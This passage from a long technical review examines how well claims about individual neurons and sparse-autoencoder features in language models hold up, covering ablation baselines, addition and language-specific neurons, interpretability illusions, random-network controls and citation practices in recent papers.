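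Comparing a probe on a small set of coordinates with a probe on the full layer shows how much information the small set misses. In the planning study, probes on the 50 most selective coordinates had larger errors than a probe on all 5,120. Equal errors would still not have shown that the other coordinates contain little information, an inference that was mistakenly drawn about the sentiment unit in 2017.

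The comparison with an untrained network comes last because the others use only the trained model and would miss a method that finds plausible neurons in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for this kind of false discovery a low bar. Neurons that pass this test can still do no better than random neurons from the same layers, so a claim of uniqueness needs both kinds of comparison.

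### What zeroing a neuron does besides removing it

Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, and only the variation within that range carries information. Setting it to 5 removes that information, while setting it to 0 also removes a constant contribution to later layers and gives them a combination of inputs that did not occur in training. If the model then fails, the failure may be unrelated to what the neuron represents. Yavuz's capital neurons were a real example, since the model depended on them even though their activations hardly varied between questions.

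Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), describe two separate ways that ablation harms a model. It removes information, and it pushes the model away from its normal states. To measure how much the replacement value matters, they ablated a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, which predicted 60.1% of tokens correctly before ablation.

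| Replacement value | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The unit's most common value | 51.3% |
| Its average value | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Values from unrelated or random text | 17.9% to 27.0% |

The same units were ablated in every row, so the differences come from what replaced their activations. Replacing activations with zero did little worse than replacing them with their average because most of these units have activations centred near zero. The result may not apply to MLP neurons, which Pochinkov and colleagues did not test.

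No replacement value is safe in every network. In the image networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Copying values from another input keeps each activation within its normal range, but it can still combine activations that never occur together, as the last row of the table suggests. Copying works best between inputs that differ only in the concept under study.

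Zeroing neurons can also make it look as if a model doesn't use them when it does. In multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in the second layer without changing the model's predictions. Zeroing 600 to 700 caused many errors, but most were meaningless punctuation, which is a sign of general damage. For gender in Spanish, zeroing the top 50 neurons caused errors in 1% of cases, and none of them was a change of gender. Shifting the same 50 toward the other gender caused errors in 49% of cases, and in 37% of cases the model produced the same word with its gender changed.

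## Neuron claims that held up under stronger tests

In several cases, the original neurons still stood out after researchers searched large amounts of text for unexpected responses or switched off thousands of other neurons for comparison.

### Neurons for French and for code

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most $k$ neurons. A probe with $k = 1$ uses a single neuron, and raising $k$ shows how much additional neurons help. They tested more than 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

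Antverg and Belinkov showed that a good probe can perform well even when its neurons are badly ranked. For small values of $k$, Gurnee and colleagues avoided ranking by using an algorithm that provably finds the best set of $k$ neurons. They first narrowed the candidates to the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two labels, so the guarantee applies only to sets drawn from that shortlist.

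Some of their results show that a near-perfect probe can be misleading. They looked for neurons that respond to compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", but not to phrases that share only one of the words. Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases, as superposition would predict. The summed activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" from nearly everything else in the data.

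Neurons that respond to a particular kind of text held up better. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that were active almost only in French, in code written in the language Go, or in US patent documents. They had selected these neurons by their average activation over a passage, which can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. So they also recorded the activation on every token and compared activations on the same token in different contexts. One neuron responded to "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only when it appeared in Go code.

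Setting a French neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting French text but barely affected other text, so general damage to the model can't explain the effect. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons) but only 0.2% in the largest (about 524,000). A single neuron in a large model can therefore still detect French while having almost no influence on how well the model predicts it.

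Gurnee and colleagues warned that it is "extremely difficult to prove" that a neuron has only one meaning. Many of the code neurons were inactive in code comments, and the French neuron responded to French names in text that wasn't French. Other features that activate a neuron are even harder to rule out when they are rare. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which are too rare in a random sample of other text to affect the score much.

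### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have found the answer by moving around it. When the researchers took the part of the model's internal state that represents the result of this question and copied it into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

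The addition takes place largely in the MLP of layer 18. To find the neurons involved, they first learned a small set of directions $R$ in the residual stream that carries the sum. They then measured how much of each neuron's output vector $v_i$ lies within those directions:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_i\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

A neuron that writes only to these directions scores 1, and a random vector would score about 0.06. Twenty-eight of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. Feucht and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the other tasks and found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these, an hours neuron, were among the original 28. This is good evidence that the neurons are general across tasks, since the procedure didn't force the sets to overlap.

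The table shows the model's accuracy with the 28 neurons zeroed, and with all the other neurons in the layer zeroed instead. The questions about months, weekdays and hours cover one cycle. For example, the month questions add one to twelve months.

| Task | Unaltered | The 28 neurons off | All others in the layer off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
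| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |

The results don't include a test of zeroing 28 random neurons, but the third column of figures largely makes up for this. Zeroing the other 14,308 neurons lowered the addition score by 8 points, so zeroing a random 28 of them would be very unlikely to lower it by 70. The comparison also helps with another weakness, that Feucht and colleagues chose the 0.4 cutoff by eye. A different cutoff would change how many neurons were selected, but it wouldn't change how much the layer's work depends on this small group.

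The neurons also fall into groups whose activations repeat as the sum rises, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A group with period 10 responds the same way to 14 and 24, so it represents the last digit, while a group with period 2 represents whether the sum is odd or even. Zeroing only the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from 14 to 13 or 15. General damage to the model probably would not cause this particular kind of error.

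New wordings gave more mixed results. For one rephrased weekday question, zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 50.0%, much as before. For a question about the time of a flight, accuracy started at 39.5% and fell to 23.0% with the 28 neurons zeroed and to 20.3% with all the others in the layer zeroed, so the rest of the layer mattered at least as much for that wording. The set also seems to lack some neurons for large numbers, because most of the errors with only these 28 neurons active occurred when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and did not test subtraction.

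*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found a similar concentration in the related model Llama 3 8B. The parts of the model that do arithmetic worked nearly as well with only 1% of the neurons in an MLP layer as with all of them. Individual neurons in the first layer followed simple patterns, such as numbers above 100 or numbers ending in 8.

### Finding the same neurons more cheaply

Learning the directions that carry a sum requires a researcher to know what to look for. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* tested whether a cheaper score could find the addition neurons. For a neuron with activation $h_i$, the score is

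$$a_i = \left| h_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_i} \right|$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's top prediction. This estimates how much zeroing the neuron would change the log probability of that prediction, assuming that the effect is proportional to the change in activation. One forward and one backward pass give the score for every neuron.

The top 40 neurons in layer 18 for each task included 17 of the 28 addition neurons, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. A random 40 would contain 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons on average, so the agreement is far from chance. The measure doesn't penalise extra neurons, and 26 of the top 40 for weekdays were not in the reference set. Those neurons might help with another part of the task, such as naming a day. The two studies also share several researchers, the model and the prompts, so the result shows that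 two methods agree but is not an independent replication.

The study then used the score to search for groups of neurons without choosing a concept first. It scored neurons on ten million prompts, connected those that often ranked highly together, and split the resulting network into groups of up to 128. A group explained a prediction in one or more layers if it passed three tests on new prompts:

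- Zeroing the group substantially changed the model's next-token probabilities.
- Zeroing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except a few that rank among the highest-scoring on more than 20% of prompts, left the probabilities nearly unchanged.
- Zeroing the group as well as those others changed the probabilities substantially, which shows that the layers mattered for this prompt.

At least one group passed for 10.3% of the new prompts. The study tried many groups and combinations of layers on each prompt, so some would have passed by luck. To estimate how many, it shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping group sizes the same. In a smaller run, the shuffled groups covered 2.91% of prompts and the real ones 9.94%. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the result, but the result is far from a general explanation of the model. A group that passes in one layer explains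 only that layer's contribution, and just 3.3% of prompts had a group that passed in twelve or more layers.

The clearest case is the group of six neurons for "an" and a following vowel. The study tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the group was active, and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, where zero means no change. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons, the six plus four in the same layers that score highly on more than 20% of prompts, gave a median of 0.053. The group is also selective. Of the 20,339 prompts in the wider collection on which the full group passed all three tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

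### Circuits with about 200 neurons

A circuit is a set of components that together produce one behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". It ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested them on 40 new pairs. When the test fixed all but about 200 MLP neurons at their averages, counting neurons separately at each word position, the model still preferred the right verb form almost as strongly as before. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference.

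This result concerns hidden values inside the MLP. Circuits made from coordinates of the MLP's output had to be about 100 times as large, so some earlier pessimism about neurons may come from studying the wrong kind of unit. The neuron circuits were also compared with circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. The neuron circuits were somewhat larger when neurons were scored with integrated gradients, but about the same size with a better scoring method.

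The new sentences followed the same templates as the old ones, so they test generality only weakly. The evidence is weaker still for the paper's more ambitious example, in which the model must work out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The automatic method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. But the researchers chose both the neurons and the strength of each change, which made success easier.

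### Language-specific neurons

The work on language-specific neurons shows how a broad claim can survive in a narrower form. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, claimed that a model's proficiency in a language depends mostly on a small subset of neurons. They ran text in seven languages through Llama 2 and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. They then scaled each neuron's seven frequencies to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

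$$H_i = -\sum_{l} p_{i,l} \ln p_{i,l}$$

Entropy is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. For example, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of 0.75. A neuron equally active in all seven has the maximum, 1.95. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those rarely active in any language.

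Zeroing the neurons for one language mostly worsened the model's predictions in that language, and the pattern recurred in four other model families. The results were less consistent for written answers. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 70B's answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
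| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Switching off the neurons chosen for a language lowered the quality of written answers, while switching off random neurons had little effect. But the effect was not always limited to that language. Switching off the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as switching off the French neurons did. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French and Spanish scores by about a point each, slightly more than it lowered the Vietnamese score.

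There is better evidence that language-specific neurons control which language the model writes in. Llama 2 70B often answered foreign-language questions in English. Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their average in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian, from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese and from 73% to 90% for French, with little change in the quality of the answers. They report no random-neuron control for this experiment, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to make a model write good Indonesian.

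Later studies support this part of the claim. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) used the same entropy score to select 1% to 5% of neurons. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, cite it among the studies confirming that changing such neurons can switch a model's language. They also add the missing comparison with random neurons. In Llama 3.2 1B, they took the neurons specific to Hindi in its usual script and replaced their activations with the averages for English. The model then wrote fluent English, while doing the same to matched random neurons changed perplexity by only 3%.

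Verma and colleagues' results also suggest that "language-specific" neurons follow the written form of a language more than its grammar or identity. When they applied the entropy score to the same sentences in their usual script and in Latin letters, the two sets of neurons usually had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3. The neurons for the Latin-letter version had almost none in common with those for English. Shuffling the words had much less effect, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages such as Japanese and Thai. Tang and colleagues had similarly found that Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, also shared about 25% of their neurons.

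Verma and colleagues found that larger models used mostly separate neurons for Hindi in Latin letters even though they could translate it reasonably well, so a failure to understand the text probably doesn't explain the separation. They produced the Latin text with an automatic converter, and it may differ from what people type.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether language-specific neurons could make a model better at a task in another language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples, then tested them in other languages with the neurons for the test language fixed at typical values. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest gain was 0.6 points, and many settings lowered accuracy.

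Results on XQuAD, a question-answering test, varied much more. One setting raised the share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56% to 61%, while another lowered it from 56% to 10%. Because there were so many settings and their effects had no consistent direction, the five-point gain is weak evidence that the method helps.

Mondal and colleagues suggest that fixing the neurons' values destroys information the task needs because the neurons are polysemantic. Even if a neuron has only one meaning, fixing it at one value removes any useful variation in its activity. Mondal and colleagues then trained the neurons, which did no better than training random neurons. That comparison is weak evidence about the neurons, because the training also changed the attention layers, which may have learned everything the task required.

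Zeroing the neurons made the models much worse at predicting text in the corresponding language, but in Llama it lowered XNLI accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. This makes sense if the neurons mainly help produce text in a given language, since an XNLI answer is one of three labels. The claim that the neurons control the output language therefore holds up well, but the broader claim about proficiency does not.

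### What these cases have in common

Most of these neurons serve a narrow function that can be defined formally, such as addition or subject-verb agreement. Formal definitions make labels reliable and allow precise predictions, for example that removing the odd-and-even neurons will produce answers that are off by one. Truthfulness and safety have no such exact definitions. It is therefore possible that models represent all these concepts in similar ways and that the formal ones are just easier to test.

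The claims of control that held up best also concern sets of neurons, ranging from six for "an" to about 23,000 for all seven languages in Llama 2 70B. A single French neuron had very little influence in a large model. The best evidence comes from interventions on tasks or prompts that weren't used to select the neurons. For example, intervening on neurons found with plain addition disrupted answers to questions about weekdays.

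This pattern has exceptions. A word's syntactic role is a formal property, but Durrani and colleagues needed about 1,500 of BERT's units to come close to full accuracy on it. The Barack Obama neuron has no formal function, yet it strongly affected a model's recall of facts about him. Skill neurons also reappeared in a second architecture, even though judging sentiment is much less exact than addition.

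The cases are also few and closely related. The work on addition, neuron groups and verb agreement relied mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and the search for neuron groups may favour common, simple behaviours because those behaviours appear in more prompts. Researchers could learn more by studying a concept like truthfulness with the test that keeps only the chosen neurons, using several models and open-ended answers.

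## How research practice changed, and where the same errors returned

Many researchers responded to the problems with single neurons by studying other units, first directions and then, from 2023, the features of sparse autoencoders. Some also proposed stricter tests, such as Cavus and colleagues' five-step protocol. The new units solved some problems, but claims about them often failed the same tests that had weakened the claims about neurons.

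### Why researchers moved to directions and sparse features

A direction can represent a concept that is spread over many neurons, so it copes with superposition. But fitting one usually requires labelled examples, which means that researchers find only the concepts they look for. A sparse autoencoder does without the labels. It is a second network that takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

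$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. There are many more features than coordinates, for example 73,728 features for the 2,304 coordinates of a layer in Gemma 2 2B. For the pentagon network, an ideal autoencoder would have five features and would represent the activations (0.31, 0.95) as "feature 2 at full strength". A language model usually labels each feature afterwards, based on texts that activate it.

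There is some evidence that switching from neurons to autoencoder features helped. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites measurements in which the features were less polysemantic than neurons. It also describes an autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, which suggests that the old objections to probes still apply. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) had already made this point, noting in particular that a feature can correlate with a concept without affecting the model's output.

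### A swap that works through an unused pathway

To test a direction, researchers often copy the component along it from one input to another, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. If the output changes as expected, it is natural to conclude that the model uses this direction for the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. One of their examples is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$:

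$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third does.

Suppose the input is 1, and the experimenter copies in the activation for an input of 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so the swap adds 2 to each of the first two units. The hidden state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The output changes even though the third unit doesn't, because the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, is used to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

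MLP layers can contain many such directions because they have more neurons than the residual stream has coordinates, so many combinations of activations cancel out in the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for them in GPT-2 with sentences that introduce two people, describe one giving something to the other, and stop just before the recipient's name. They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, most of its effect disappeared. They also showed that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit could therefore work through a dormant pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact, which may explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between locating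 facts and editing them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test also rejects genuine directions. In the three-unit network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), the third unit alone. Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. After the same removal, the supposedly illusory direction raises the output to 2.6, a loss of only 60%, so the test wrongly ranks it above the genuine one.

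Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps along MLP directions made the model choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on the change in the gap between the two names' scores, which reached 46.7% when only 4.2% of answers changed. In their experiments on facts, they had fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, which risks overfitting.

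Wu and colleagues' reply undermines the test, but the example still stands. The second unit is zero for every input, so it can't carry the input in ordinary operation, however well the swap works. They would call the dormant pathway a fact about the network, not an illusion. That is reasonable if the question is what the network can be made to do, but a claim about a neuron or direction is usually about what the network does without intervention. Both sides found a usable direction in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely.

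### Autoencoder features from random networks

An autoencoder's features might be interpretable because of what the language model has learned, or because text has a lot of structure. To separate these explanations, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which words in new texts activated each feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The trained versions had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

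A random network can score well because its activations still depend on which word it receives. One feature from an untrained network responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", and such features are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few. The autoencoders had captured an effect of training that the usual score could not detect.

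Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover features that are known in advance. They built artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Three other designs recovered almost none, though they still reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were the most common ones, so an autoencoder could easily miss a rare concept.

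In a second experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had partly random weights. In their main comparison, the ordinary autoencoders seemed to have little advantage. They scored 0.90 for interpretability, 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.72 for editing facts, while the partly random versions scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73.

But the version that did best was only partly random, because each feature's direction could change as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start, which is a lot of learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation reproduced fell from 0.85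 to 0.58 in one design. Detection scores were less affected, and in one comparison the fixed and ordinary versions both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, which is the selection problem that affects neurons too.

### Simple probes and prompts as baselines

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoder features, even if imperfect, could help when data is scarce or unreliable. It used 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary probes, then repeated the choice with autoencoder probes added to the options. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test accuracy fell slightly. Adding these probes didn't help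 on average when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison using mislabelled training data, autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression.

Probes built on these features also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in test texts written in a different language from the training texts. The eight features chosen for the probe included one for mentions of living rooms and another described as responding to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the living-room feature raised the AUROC by 0.024. Readable labels helped to find the problem, but the selection method had still chosen features that only happened to correlate with the phrase.

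*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to steering, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. To steer well, a method had to make the model write about the concept while staying fluent and following the user's instruction. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, simple methods such as the difference between average activations did best. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from published descriptions of their own features. But the comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the supervised methods had labelled training examples for each concept.

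Poor labels may explain part of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball", and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. Steering then scored close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still below prompting. However, they first discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and then kept only the 50 best matches. Their result shows that some features steer well, but an autoencoder may still lack a good feature for a concept a user names. Using labelled data also removes much of the advantage autoencoders were meant to have.

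### An effect in the wrong direction

A set of features can beat a random control and still not do what the researcher hoped. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (ICML 2026), Vicentino looked for features that distinguish people and things a model has learned about from ones it hasn't. In Qwen3.6-27B, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary probe. The confidence intervals overlapped, and Vicentino concluded that the feature's advantage was interpretability, not accuracy.

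The next step was to test whether such features could make the model better at declining questions it couldn't answer. Changing one feature had no effect. Ablating 200 features, or 0.3% of the total, had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of ablating 200 random ones, which by the usual standard was strong evidence of control. But the ablation had made the model confabulate more. When another language model checked the answers about known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, the share of right ones had fallen from 8% to zero, and the share that were neither had fallen from 30% to 23%.

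Accuracy started at 8%, which is very low for supposedly known entities, so the test could show only a small loss of correct answers. The rise in wrong answers is harder to dismiss. A random control can show that the chosen features matter more than others, but researchers have to check the answers to find out whether the change is an improvement.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes a common framework for these problems. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as an uncertain estimate from limited data and rule out alternative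 explanations.

Under this proposal, researchers first state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. For an explanation $e$, the expected error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set and $D$ measures the difference between two answers. For a neuron claim, each question could be what the model would output with certain neurons silenced, and the possible explanations could be all sets of ten neurons. If a single set has the lowest error, the task identifies it. If several sets tie, the researcher should report all of them.

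A preference for small sets of components may not decide between explanations that fit equally well. Suppose a network has two equally simple pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour alone. Silencing everything outside either pathway leaves the behaviour intact, so each looks like a complete explanation. Silencing one component at a time can reveal that neither explanation is complete. The paper therefore recommends asking a richer set of questions for this problem, and considering a narrower class of explanations when many probes fit the same data.

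It also recommends running the same method on suitable alternatives, such as networks with random weights. In one experiment, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. A random network still carries information about which words are present, so a probe can learn that "awful" is negative. The comparison measures what training adds, and it found no clear addition, though this doesn't mean that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. A similar experiment with place names found that the later layers of a small Pythia model represented location better than randomised layers.

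Some researchers expect better methods to solve the problem, but the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. It also argues that even if a network implements one true algorithm, as others believe, the evidence has to distinguish that algorithm from its rivals. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. It acknowledges that researchers could choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, and calls only for them to declare the choice.

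Gemma 3 4B has about $10^{49}$ possible sets of ten MLP neurons, so nobody could list all the sets that fit equally well. Researchers can realistically only sample alternatives, as they already do with random-neuron controls. A precise estimate would not have helped in Vicentino's case either, because the main problem was that the quantity measured did not match the claim. The paper includes this kind of mismatch among its four types of failure, but someone still has to read the answers to notice it.

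### Two research communities

Some of these checks were already old when researchers applied them to autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Their history of the field suggests why such lessons might spread slowly.

Two communities studied the same models. One came from natural-language processing (NLP), where researchers had been analysing neurons and training probes since about 2016 and had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The other used the name "mechanistic interpretability", which Chris Olah coined in 2020 for work on image models. It turned to language models in 2021 and attracted many people from outside the field who were worried about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 most of its work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers, and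 many NLP researchers didn't know about it. Popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, after much of the early criticism of probes had been published.

Separate venues and reading lists plausibly contributed to the repeated mistakes, but they can't fully explain them. As early as 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared autoencoder features from trained and random one-layer models and found that their scores differed. Makelov and colleagues, who came from the newer community, cited the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT. Neuron analysis also began within NLP, so some of the overstated claims came from the same community as their critics. Saphra and Wiegreffe drew on publications, guides and social-media posts, but did not measure how quickly corrections spread.

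### How three papers from 2026 cite contested claims

Researchers have less reason to discuss a claim's critics when they build on the claim than when they test it. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (February 2026), Liang, Wang and Wang cite the knowledge-neuron and skill-neuron papers as earlier work on general abilities. They then cite several safety-neuron studies that they say "collectively establish that safety mechanisms are highly sparse", involving less than 1% of a model's parameters. Their summary omits the objections to all of these claims, the fact that the 2024 safety-neuron study used about 5% of MLP neurons, and the evidence against a separate region for safety that Ponkshe and colleagues published in 2025.

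Liang and colleagues are more cautious when they introduce their method, calling sparse localisation an assumption. They support it with an experiment in which amplifying neurons found with English prompts made answers safer in several languages. But they describe no random-neuron control for that experiment, so it doesn't show that those particular neurons were necessary.

In the same month, Korznikov and colleagues cite the main claims for sparse autoencoders, then devote a section to negative results, including poor generalisation and sensitivity to the starting weights. Jørgensen and Hansen, in May, defend autoencoders but describe the AxBench result in their abstract and concede that prompting still works better. They also cite the BERT illusion as a reason to test feature labels by steering instead of relying on examples.

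Both of these papers are about whether autoencoders work, so they could hardly leave out the criticism, while Liang and colleagues wanted to use safety neurons for something else. Three papers are too few to show how common either practice is, and apparently no one has counted how often papers that cite neuron claims also cite the critiques.
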